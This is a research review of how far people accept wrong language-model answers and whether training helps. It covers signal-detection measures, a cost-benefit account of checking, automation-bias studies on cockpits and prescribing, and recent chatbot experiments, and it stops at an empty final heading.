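# Training people to check language-model output, and the evidence on overreliance

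## What overreliance on a language model means and how it is measured

Overreliance on a language model means accepting, or acting on, output that is wrong. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next, given the request and the text so far. Developers train it on a vast body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people use them to summarise documents, write code, look up case law and ask about symptoms. Much of the output is right, but some is false, and the false parts tend to read as smoothly as the rest. Researchers call false content stated as fact a hallucination.

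In the summer of 2026, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks. According to *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the results by TRT Haber, the answers were usually right, but the wrong ones came in the same confident tone. One question asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year. On 4 August, Gemini answered 12,210. Full Fact traced this figure to a running total of 14,526 up to 1 August, minus the 2,316 arrivals in July. The subtraction is correct, but the result covers 1 August as well as January to June.

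Finding that mistake takes verification, which means checking an output against something else, such as a source, a test or one's own working. Nobody could find it by rereading the answer. Verification takes time, effort and skill, and many users skip it. Employers, schools and hospitals have responded with courses that try to make people check. Finding out whether such a course works requires choosing carefully what to count.

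### Reliance, trust and automation bias

Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer from the model, and underreliance is rejecting or ignoring a right one. Appropriate reliance requires both accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

All of these terms describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust from reliance because people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, whatever they think of it. Automation bias, one cause of overreliance, is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for evidence oneself. The classic definition, quoted in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), describes people using the aid "as a heuristic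 replacement for vigilant information-seeking and processing". Overreliance can also come from a lack of knowledge, since a user may look hard at a wrong answer and still be unable to see what is wrong with it.

There is a dispute over whether accepting a wrong answer is always the user's mistake. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, relays an example from Fok and Weld in which a person who is right 60% of the time works with a system that is right 99.999% of the time. An unsure person who follows the system is behaving sensibly, even on the rare occasion when it errs. Following it on that occasion is overreliance if judged by outcome but appropriate if judged by strategy, because the system could be expected to do better than the person. Most studies judge by outcome, since an experimenter who knows the right answers can count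 how often users accept wrong ones. By that measure, even a reasonable user will show some overreliance, and a training course that drove the figure to zero might do harm.

### Kinds of training

AI-literacy training teaches people how models work, where they fail and how to use them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that it could also correct misconceptions, such as the belief that a model's explanation of its answer shows how it actually reached that answer, and could give ordinary users a plain summary of how well a model performs. But the term covers very different kinds of training, and a result for one may not hold for another.

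The cheapest form of training is a text that warns that chatbots invent facts and perhaps explains why. A tutorial leads the learner through the material in steps, usually on a screen, with examples that someone else has picked. In a workshop with practice, people use a model themselves on realistic tasks with an instructor in the room, but they may never learn which of the outputs they accepted were wrong. In practice with feedback on real errors, the learner judges actual model outputs, some of them faulty, and finds out after each judgement whether it was correct.

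Onboarding is instruction or practice before a person first uses a particular system. It can take any of these forms, but it is specific to that system. For example, a hospital introducing software that drafts clinical notes can show its doctors the mistakes this software makes, which a general course on chatbots cannot do.

The training formats probably have different effects. A warning that models make things up gives readers a reason to doubt every answer equally. It doesn't help them tell good answers from bad ones unless it also explains which answers deserve doubt or how to check an answer. Feedback on real errors might help them tell the difference. Testing this prediction requires a measure that separates general suspicion from the ability to tell right from wrong.

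### The usual experiment

To measure overreliance, a researcher takes questions with known answers and prepares model outputs for them, some of which are wrong. Often the researcher plants the errors by writing them or selecting them in advance. Participants see the outputs one at a time and accept or reject each. The overreliance rate is the share of wrong outputs they accept, and the underreliance rate is the share of correct outputs they reject. To test a training course, the researcher randomly assigns people to take it or not and compares both rates between the groups.

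Overreliance and underreliance rates both matter, but studies often report only one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour. Thirteen reported an overreliance rate and eight an underreliance rate, though some of the others used related measures. Twenty used lay participants, and seven used a simulated system instead of a working one.

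A person who gives the same wrong answer as the system may have believed it already, in which case the system didn't cause the error. Most of the experiments in the review therefore have participants answer first, then see the system's answer, then decide whether to revise their own. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the outcomes that count under this design. A person who was right and receives wrong advice either keeps their answer (correct self-reliance) or switches (overreliance). A person who was wrong and receives right advice either switches (correct reliance on the AI) or keeps their answer (incorrect self-reliance). The design separates these outcomes clearly, but few people write down their own answer before opening a chatbot, and having to do so may make participants more thoughtful than usual.

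Classifying a user's response as acceptance or rejection also works better for some outputs than others. It suits a multiple-choice answer, or a citation that either exists or does not, but it is harder to apply to a three-page memo. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a user may keep a memo's argument, discard one of its figures and rewrite the ending over several rounds of conversation. They propose measuring how much of the text survives into the user's final draft and recording whether the user opened the sources, though both measures are less simple than counting the errors a user accepts.

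### A worked example

Suppose a user sees 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. Before training, the user accepts 16 of the 20 wrong answers and 72 of the 80 right ones. After either of two training courses, the user accepts 12 wrong answers, but course A also lowers the number of right answers accepted to 60, while course B leaves it at 72.

On the overreliance rate alone the courses tie, since both cut it from 80% to 60%. To separate them, researchers borrow a measure from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied the theory to people who oversee AI. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used it for advice-taking: following right advice is a hit, and following wrong advice is a false alarm. The measure of discrimination,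 written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes 0.67 and 90% becomes 1.28. A d′ of zero means that the user accepts wrong answers as readily as right ones. Before training, the invented user scores 1.28 − 0.84 = 0.44. After course A the sum is 0.67 − 0.25 = 0.42, and after course B it is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03.

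The response bias c measures how readily the user accepts answers, regardless of their quality. It is the negative of the average of the same two z-scores, so a negative value means the user leans towards accepting answers.

| | Wrong accepted (of 20) | Right accepted (of 80) | Overreliance rate | Underreliance rate | d′ | c | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16 | 72 | 80% | 10% | 0.44 | −1.06 | 76 |
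| After course A | 12 | 60 | 60% | 25% | 0.42 | −0.46 | 68 |
| After course B | 12 | 72 | 60% | 10% | 1.03 | −0.77 | 80 |

Course A made the user more suspicious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, an ability called discrimination. The user caught four more errors but also rejected twelve more good answers. Course B improved the user's discrimination.

A user who accepted every answer without checking would make 80 correct decisions, more than this user makes before training and the same number as after course B (last column). Whether course A was worthwhile depends on the stakes. If the answers are drug doses, catching four more errors may well justify twelve needless rejections.

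In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI judge for teaching videos, experts caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of correct outputs, a d′ of about 1.1. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, most of them on older classifiers. Where the person and the system disagreed, people took the system's advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. That gives a d′ of roughly 0.43, almost the same as the invented user's before training. But these people leaned towards refusing advice, so teaching them to be more suspicious would have made their decisions worse.

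The measure has weaknesses. It assumes that how correct answers seem to a user follows a bell curve, with the same width for right and wrong answers. If a user accepts every wrong answer or none, the z-score is infinite, and researchers have to adjust the counts slightly. The measure is also noisy enough that one user's drop from 16 to 12 out of 20 could easily be luck, so a trial needs many users.

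### The share of wrong answers

Many experiments make half of the items wrong, which gives a precise comparison for a given number of trials. Deployed models err less often in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart covering models from 2025, shows at least one major false claim in 4.8% of responses from gpt-5-thinking and 11.6% from gpt-5-main. OpenAI produced these figures itself and has since replaced both models. Models make more errors on harder questions. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT misjudged about a fifth of more than 700 scientific claims. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that nearly 36% of chatbot answers about elections contained a factual error in tests by the start-up Forum AI,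 which graded the answers with its own AI model.

The share of wrong answers can determine whether a course helps or harms. With the invented user's acceptance rates, course A raises the average number of correct decisions from 55 to 57.5 when 50 of 100 answers are wrong, but lowers it from 86.5 to about 73 when only 5 are wrong. A course that seems mildly helpful in the laboratory can therefore lead to worse decisions at work, even if people behave in exactly the same way in both places.

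A trainee who catches planted errors when half of the chatbot answers are wrong may well catch a smaller share when only one in twenty is, because people tend to miss more of what they search for when it is rare. The best evidence comes from specialists doing their own job in breast screening, where only three or four women in a thousand have cancer. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workflow over nine months, slowly enough that cancers remained at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 added images in one sitting, with cancer in half, and missed 12%. They knew the second reading was an experiment, so the rate of disease was not the only difference, and the study did not involve AI.

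The same effect also occurs in training. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, ran a field experiment on a platform where people sort images of blood cells, 20% of them cancerous. Some workers received feedback on practice images with that same share of cancerous cells, and others on a set in which half were cancerous. Workers who practiced on the second set missed fewer cancerous cells, and their misses and false alarms were more evenly balanced. Practice with many errors can therefore change how readily people object, and if an evaluation ignores false alarms, this change could look like skill.

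Laboratory results may also overstate overreliance. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study of face matching, notes that wrong decisions in an experiment have no consequences, so participants may go along with the AI more than they would at work.

### Knowledge tests and self-reports

Measuring behaviour is laborious, so many evaluations of training use a quiz or questionnaire. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier studies by whether they looked at scepticism, verification or reliance. The distinction is useful because a person can score full marks on a quiz about invented citations, then paste in an unchecked citation from a chatbot an hour before a deadline. A quiz measures what people know when asked, but whether they check citations also depends on remembering to do so without a prompt and thinking it worth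 the effort.

Raees and Papangelis conclude that ratings of trust and confidence also do not necessarily show whether reliance is appropriate, since a user can express high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them. Self-reports can also miss changes in behaviour. Schlicker and colleagues had 48 physicians and final-year medical students classify heart sounds with an AI whose accuracy fell in steps from 90% to zero. Participants overrode some of its bad advice, but only 12.5% reported afterwards, unprompted, that they had noticed a decline.

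Even a record that someone checked an output does not rule out overreliance, because the check may be unable to expose the fault or the person may not act on the result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software by itself. They felt confident but missed silent defects because their generic checks could not have exposed them. In *EduPanel*, experts often recognised a faulty output but left their own rating unchanged.

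The most convincing test would plant known errors in people's ordinary work and count how many they miss. Evans and colleagues did this with mammograms. The radiologists had consented beforehand, and safeguards kept the inserted cases out of official reports. None of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case during normal work, and the researchers suggested that hospitals could use the method as a routine audit.

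## What earlier research on decision aids found, and what the cost of checking changes

From the 1990s onwards, researchers put deliberate errors into cockpit displays, plant-control software and prescribing alerts, and counted how many people accepted them. These decision aids issue a short recommendation or warning, and people sometimes followed a wrong one even when an accurate instrument in front of them showed otherwise. Several of the experiments also tested training, so they are a useful benchmark for courses on language models.

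Researchers distinguish two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, the plainest form of overreliance. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a doctor prescribes a dangerous combination of drugs because no alert appeared.

### Telling people to check

Skitka reported five studies for NASA in *Automation*. In one, 80 students flew simulated flights on a computer. Each tracked a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever the plane passed a marker on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red. Half of the students also had an automated monitor that announced these events and told them how to respond. Across 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the monitor could fail and that the map and gauges never failed.

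Students with the monitor missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, against 0.18 for students working without it, and they followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. The monitor still helped overall, as students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for the others. In medicine, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) similarly report in *Automation bias* that most research finds clinical decision support improves performance overall, but that people often fail to recognise the new errors it can introduce.

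Afterwards the students estimated that the monitor's instructions had been right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They had followed its mistakes even though they thought it less reliable than it was. A stronger warning about its reliability would have made their estimates even less accurate.

In another study, Skitka compared three ways of briefing 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. One group was told they could check the monitor against the map and gauges, and another was told they must. The third was also told to check everything, but first learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. Of the monitor's six wrong instructions, the "could" group followed 3.84 on average, the "must" group 3.31 and the group that learned about the errors 2.59. Only the last group did reliably better than the others.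 Neither adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen instruction nor having a second crew member had any effect.

Training made no difference to omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. This may be because people have no cue to look for a problem when the aid is silent, unlike when it gives a wrong instruction they can check.

The students were working for course credit and started the task minutes after the training, so we can't tell from the study whether the benefit would last a week. Skitka also did not report whether the better-informed group ignored more of the monitor's correct instructions. This omission matters less than it would in a study of chatbots, because the students could always find the right answer by glancing at an accurate gauge or map.

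Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed this field and reached a more pessimistic conclusion, that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. They found it in both experts and novices, and in both teams and individuals. The two positions are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate". Skitka's best training cut commission errors by about a third, but people who received it still followed 43% of the aid's wrong instructions.

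Accountability also has a mixed record. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated scenarios. Varying how accountable the pilots were for their performance made no significant difference, but pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and were less likely to make errors. The researchers made that comparison after the fact, and it may only show that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check. Pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that were never there, which is another reason to distrust people's accounts of their own checking.

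### Practising with the aid's failures

A trainer can let people experience an aid's failures instead of just describing them. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process. The aid raised an alarm when something went wrong and diagnosed the fault. During training, some participants experienced missed alarms, while others only heard that failures might occur. Those who had experienced missed alarms later monitored the alarm function more carefully and made fewer omission errors. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others and made as many commission errors.

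The practice therefore helped people with the failure they had practised, but not with a different failure of the same aid. With only 24 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest carry-over. Still, a course that shows people one or two famous chatbot mistakes relies on the benefit carrying over to other mistakes.

In a related experiment, *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and whether the failure was their first or second. They found that failures affected people more strongly than good experiences did. This is encouraging for practice-based courses, though the lesson may fade once trainees go back to a system that is usually right.

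### Prescribing alerts

In research on prescribing software, checking takes more than a glance. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment in which participants used software that warned them about unsafe prescriptions. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors, but more than half of the participants acted on incorrect ones. The researchers concluded that clinicians need to verify alerts, but that the interventions tested up to then, including those focused on verification, had achieved little.

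Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, looked at whether participants opened the relevant drug references. Fewer did so when the software gave wrong advice than when they had no software, and participants who spent a smaller share of their time on the references made more errors. The link between time and errors is a correlation, so it does not prove that making everyone open the references would remove the errors. Someone who opens a reference because a trainer insists may read it less attentively than someone who has a doubt.

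Researchers had usually linked automation bias to doing several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the evidence and found the bias in single tasks too, typically ones that involved diagnosis and advice that was hard to verify. They warned that the literature was fragmented and that few studies had reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition. In the prescribing experiment, which varied task complexity directly, complexity made no difference. So the clinical evidence that people over-rely on advice because it is hard to check is suggestive but weak.

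If the older findings carry over to language models, experiments should find that:

1. Explaining how people go wrong with chatbots reduces the number of wrong answers they accept by more than an order to check does, but a large share still gets through.
2. Practice at catching one kind of fault, such as invented citations, does little for another kind, such as a flawed argument.
3. Training does less for what an answer leaves out than for what it gets wrong.
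4. Telling people that they are responsible for the result does not by itself make them check more.

### When a check is worth making

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is often a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. Many researchers have instead attributed it to mental biases or misplaced trust. Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with a suggestion from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could catch the error.

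In small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to how many wrong suggestions people accepted, but it reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, grids of 50 by 50 squares, which were hard to solve alone. Written directions ("left, left, up, right") did no better than no explanation. In an exploratory version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and participants accepted none of the wrong suggestions, though only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than 1 cent.

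These results support the idea that whether people check depends on how much effort it takes and what they gain by it. However, the mazes were an unusually favourable case, because anyone who followed the explanation through would always find the error. A language model can give a plausible argument for a false conclusion. Its explanations are also usually text, and the written directions were the version that didn't help.

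Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) reached a similar view from the wider literature on AI advice. They argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification, however the answer is explained.

The cost-benefit account can be written as a simple inequality. Let p be the chance that an output contains an error, d the chance that a check finds the error, L the loss averted by finding it, and c the cost of the check. (This d and c have nothing to do with the d′ and c of signal detection theory.) Checking pays when

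p × d × L > c

If one in ten of a chatbot's citations is wrong, and each wrong one would take an hour to correct later, an employee who considers only time should find it worthwhile to look up each citation. A look-up that takes one minute and finds 95% of the wrong citations saves an average of 0.1 × 0.95 × 60 = 5.7 minutes of later work.

Now suppose the chatbot drafts a memo, with the same one-in-ten chance of a faulty argument and the same hour lost if nobody notices. Working through the reasoning afresh takes 40 minutes and finds half of the faults. This check saves an average of only 0.1 × 0.5 × 60 = 3 minutes, so an employee who skips it may be making a perfectly good decision. The check would save time overall only if an unnoticed fault lost more than 800 minutes, which is over 13 hours of work.

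### What training can change

Each kind of training affects different terms of the inequality. The table applies some invented changes to the two examples, with all values in minutes.

| Change | Value of citation look-up | Its cost | Value of memo check | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 1 | 3 | 40 |
| A warning doubles the believed p to 0.2 | 11.4 | 1 | 6 | 40 |
| Skills training teaches a five-minute memo check that finds 40% of faults | 5.7 | 1 | 2.4 | 5 |
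| Accountability raises L tenfold, to 600 | 57 | 1 | 30 | 40 |
| A better model lowers p to 0.01 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.3 | 40 |

A warning text can change only the user's estimate of p. That might be enough for citations, since looking one up is worthwhile once the user thinks that more than about one in 57 is wrong. But a warning can't make the memo worth checking, because even if the user were certain that it contained a faulty argument, the check would take 40 minutes and its benefit would be worth only 30. A user who takes the warning seriously therefore has more reason to discard the memo than to check it.

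Skills training can raise d by teaching people a more thorough check, or lower c by teaching them a quicker one. The five-minute check in the table finds fewer faults than the 40-minute one, but it is worth doing once the loss exceeds 125 minutes, compared with 800 minutes for the longer check. Practice with feedback might also teach people which outputs are most likely to be wrong, so they could save their checks for answers where p is high.

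Accountability raises L, because a user who has to answer for a mistake loses more by it. In the table, neither skills training nor accountability alone makes the memo check worthwhile, but the two together do, because they raise the value of the five-minute check to 24 minutes. Researchers who tested each component separately could find that neither changed behaviour and wrongly conclude that the combination wouldn't either.

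*Check the box!* tested two of these levers in an experiment with an AI-based aid for choosing job applicants. In the experiment, 33 participants received information about the system's errors, 32 were told that they were responsible for the decision, and 28 formed a control group. On the first task, the group that knew about errors clicked about 22 times on one set of detail pages, against 12 in the control group and 14.5 in the responsibility group. But the same group spent only about two minutes on the pages one step above, compared with nearly four in the control group. Individuals varied so much within each group that these averages are a poor guide to how any one person would respond, but they suggest that a warning can redirect checking as well as increase it. The responsibility instruction had little effect on clicks on the detail pages, much like the manipulation of accountability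 among the pilots, presumably because L matters only if the user feels the loss as their own.

The inequality is better for showing when people ought to check than for predicting when they will. Checking a gauge took Skitka's students about a second, yet they still followed most of the wrong instructions. The cost-benefit account could still explain this, since mistakes had almost no consequences for the students and the joystick kept them busy. But many of them may have pressed the button out of habit, without weighing anything up. Training that changes the calculation will not help people who aren't calculating, and a practised routine may serve them better.

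### Why better models weaken the motive to check

Better models make fewer errors, which lowers p and makes every check worth less. Once only one citation in 100 is wrong, the one-minute look-up saves 0.57 minutes on average, which is less time than it takes. A sensible user then stops looking up citations and accepts all the wrong ones, instead of one in twenty of them as before.

The improvement can therefore increase the number of undetected errors. With the old model, 10% of citations were wrong and the user missed 5% of those, so 0.5% of all citations were undetected errors. With the better model and no checks, 1% are. The user is still better off, because they now lose an average of 0.6 minutes per citation to errors, whereas they used to lose 1.3 minutes to checks and missed errors combined. But a client or patient who is harmed by the errors and saves no time is worse off.

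Trainers who rely on alarming error rates will have a weaker case as models improve, and users who notice that the rates are out of date may dismiss the rest of the course. A course would stay useful longer if it concentrated on checks that take little effort and on outputs where a mistake would be serious. Error rates may fall more slowly in practice than on fixed tests, since people tend to give better models harder work.

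### Fluency, open-endedness and verification cost

Some writers expect the older findings to apply to language models with little change. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 opinion article on infectious-disease medicine, predicts that chatbots that advise doctors will lead to both commission and omission errors. Its evidence comes from older aids. In one study it cites, clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases, and some patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

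Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the character of language models, the design of the products and the biases of users combine to make overreliance on these models a distinct problem. People use older aids for one defined task, but they use a language model as a kind of thinking partner, on almost any subject and in ordinary conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues worry about serious individual errors and about gradual effects, such as people losing skills they no longer practise. In terms of the inequality, a person who loses skill finds fewer errors and takes longer over each check, so overreliance today could make checking less worthwhile later.

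The most obvious difference between chatbots and earlier decision aids is fluency. Unlike a warning light, a chatbot answers in prose, which can read like the work of a careful expert whether or not it is true. Clear, detailed prose is often a sign of care in human writers, and readers may trust a machine's prose for the same reason. A course can teach them not to, but that doesn't give them a reliable cue to use instead. They will probably become more suspicious without getting better at telling true answers from false ones, as with course A in the earlier example. Teaching people to look for evidence outside the text is more likely to help than lessons on spotting answers that "sound wrong", which should do little where true and false answers sound alike.

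Language-model output is also open-ended. Skitka's monitor could fail in only a few ways, and the students knew which instrument would reveal each failure. A memo can contain a wrong figure, a misquoted source or an invalid inference, or it can answer a different question from the one the user asked. If practice carries over as poorly as it did for Bahner and colleagues, a course built around invented citations should improve citation checking but not the detection of other errors. Longer memos are harder to check because they have more places for an error. A memo with 20 independent claims, each 98% likely to be right, has a 33% chance of containing at least one error. Readers also get no prompt to look for what a memo leaves out. Skitka's training had no effect on how often students missed unprompted problems, even though they had only a handful of gauges to watch.

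The effort needed to check an output varies more with language models than it did in most of the older experiments. Opening a link takes seconds, whereas judging whether a summary of a 200-page report is fair may mean reading the report. In most of the older experiments, people had a quick and accurate way to check, and even with the best instructions they missed many errors. When outputs are harder to check, the same sort of training should achieve less, and any change it produces is more likely to be blanket rejection. A trial in which every planted error is a fake citation will therefore make the training look more effective than it is.

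A good counterargument is that a chatbot can make checking easier. A pilot could not ask a cockpit alarm for its reasons, but a user can ask a chatbot for the source of a figure, the steps of a calculation or the strongest objection to its own memo. Asking for sources can replace part of a 40-minute review with several one-minute look-ups. If that is right, teaching people what to ask might help more than teaching them to be wary, because it directly reduces the effort of checking.

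The argument is strongest for facts that someone has recorded elsewhere. A link to the original figure gives the user an independent source to compare with the model's answer. A second explanation from the same model isn't independent, and it may repeat the first mistake in different words or reassure a user who was right to be doubtful. By Fok and Weld's test, the extra material helps only if it lets the user tell whether the answer is correct. In the memo example, spending a minute questioning the model is worthwhile only if it exposes more than one faulty argument in six.

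## Experiments on how often untrained people accept wrong answers

In Skitka's experiment, students followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions from a simulated cockpit monitor. In a comparable test, people who consulted a chatbot followed about four-fifths of its wrong answers. The researchers had not trained either group to check the output, so figures like these are the baseline that a course has to improve on. However, some people in the chatbot test would have given the same wrong answer without it, so the chatbot did not cause all of these errors.

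### Puzzles with an optional chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Checking an answer like this takes only a few seconds of arithmetic and no outside source.

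The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone and 238 had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer about half the time and the tempting wrong answer otherwise, each with a short explanation. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers.

Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. That gives a d′ of about 0.62, so they distinguished right answers from wrong ones a little better than people in Berger and colleagues' pooled datasets (0.43). But they leaned heavily towards accepting answers, whereas people in the pooled datasets leaned towards refusing them.

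The 79.8% covers only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot. Across all puzzles where it would have given a wrong answer, people asked for that answer and followed it about 42% of the time. Many would have made the same mistake unaided, since people working alone solved only 45.8% of the puzzles. With the chatbot available, participants solved 71.0% of the puzzles when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

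Wrong advice therefore reduced the number of correct answers by about 14 per 100 puzzles. If people who ignored the chatbot did as well as they would have without one, the whole loss came from puzzles where people consulted it, and was about 27 per 100 of those puzzles. People followed wrong advice on 80 of every 100 such puzzles, so it probably changed the result on only about a third of those 80. Across all three of Shaw and Nave's experiments, about a quarter of the people who overrode a wrong answer still got the puzzle wrong, so a course that teaches people to distrust a chatbot must also give them a way to find the right answer.

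Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though half of its answers were wrong. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who happened to receive more wrong answers from it. Participants who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow wrong advice, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

### Time pressure, pay and feedback

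In the second experiment, 485 people solved similar puzzles, some with a limit of 30 seconds each. In the third, 450 people took part online. For each correct answer, 238 of them earned 20 cents and an entry into a $20 lottery, and they learned after every puzzle whether they were right. The other 212 received neither the extra pay nor the feedback. The table gives the share of advice that people followed when they consulted the chatbot, with d′ and c calculated from those shares.

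| Condition | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 | −1.14 |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 | −0.76 |
| Second, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 | −0.52 |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 | −1.00 |
| Third, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 | −0.81 |

Pay and feedback together raised the rate at which people overrode wrong advice from 20.0% to 42.3%. People also followed slightly more of the right advice, so they got better at telling right advice from wrong, even though they had received no instruction. Evidently they already had some ability to spot the errors but hadn't been using it.

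This result is encouraging for training because a course can provide feedback on real errors. But Shaw and Nave always combined feedback with pay, so their experiment cannot show which of the two mattered. The feedback also continued throughout the task, and nobody tested whether people went on overriding wrong answers after it stopped, as they would need to do after a course.

Part of the gain came from participants thinking harder, since pay and feedback also raised accuracy on the one puzzle each person did without the chatbot, from 42.4% to 64.2%. Wrong advice still lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points in the group without pay and feedback (to 30.7%) and by about 19 in the group with them (to 45.5%), which had more correct answers to lose. These two differences are rough because they rely on a single unaided puzzle per person.

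The time limit had a less clear effect. People under time pressure followed wrong advice about as often as right advice, which suggests that they could no longer tell the two apart. But the difference from the untimed group was not statistically significant, and some people who appeared to reject the advice may have run out of time.

### Giving up "I don't know"

In the puzzle experiments, people could only solve a puzzle or fail, but at work they can often admit that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied that option in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and participants could always decline to answer.

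To make the advice wrong, the researchers picked details that people seldom write about online, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. They used StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, which almost always answered incorrectly. Participants queried the model live in the first experiment, and in the other four they saw wrong answers the researchers had recorded from it.

In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows the share of questions that people declined and the share they answered correctly, without and with the chatbot.

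| Participants | Money at stake | Declined, without → with | Correct, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 314 | No | 36% → 6% | not reported |
| 310 | No | 44% → 3% | not reported |
| 812 | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 843 | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 853 (advice always shown) | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

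The most striking figures come from different experiments. "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3% in the 310-person experiment. Correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% in the combined groups with no money at stake. Only the 812-person experiment measured confidence, which rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale when no money was at stake.

In the 843-person experiment with no money at stake, people gave wrong answers to about 40% of questions without the chatbot and 87% with it, if both shares in the table are out of all six questions. Some of the extra wrong answers replaced an "I don't know", but others must have replaced correct answers.

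Putting money at stake helped a little in the same experiment: people asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they declined questions more often. Even so, under the payment rule they would have lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for people without the chatbot and nothing for anyone who declined every question.

Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked for the answers elsewhere, so how much effort checking took is unknown. Rereading the advice could not expose the error. A participant would have needed to remember the film, find an image from it or ask a better model.

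### Is deferring to a chatbot reasonable?

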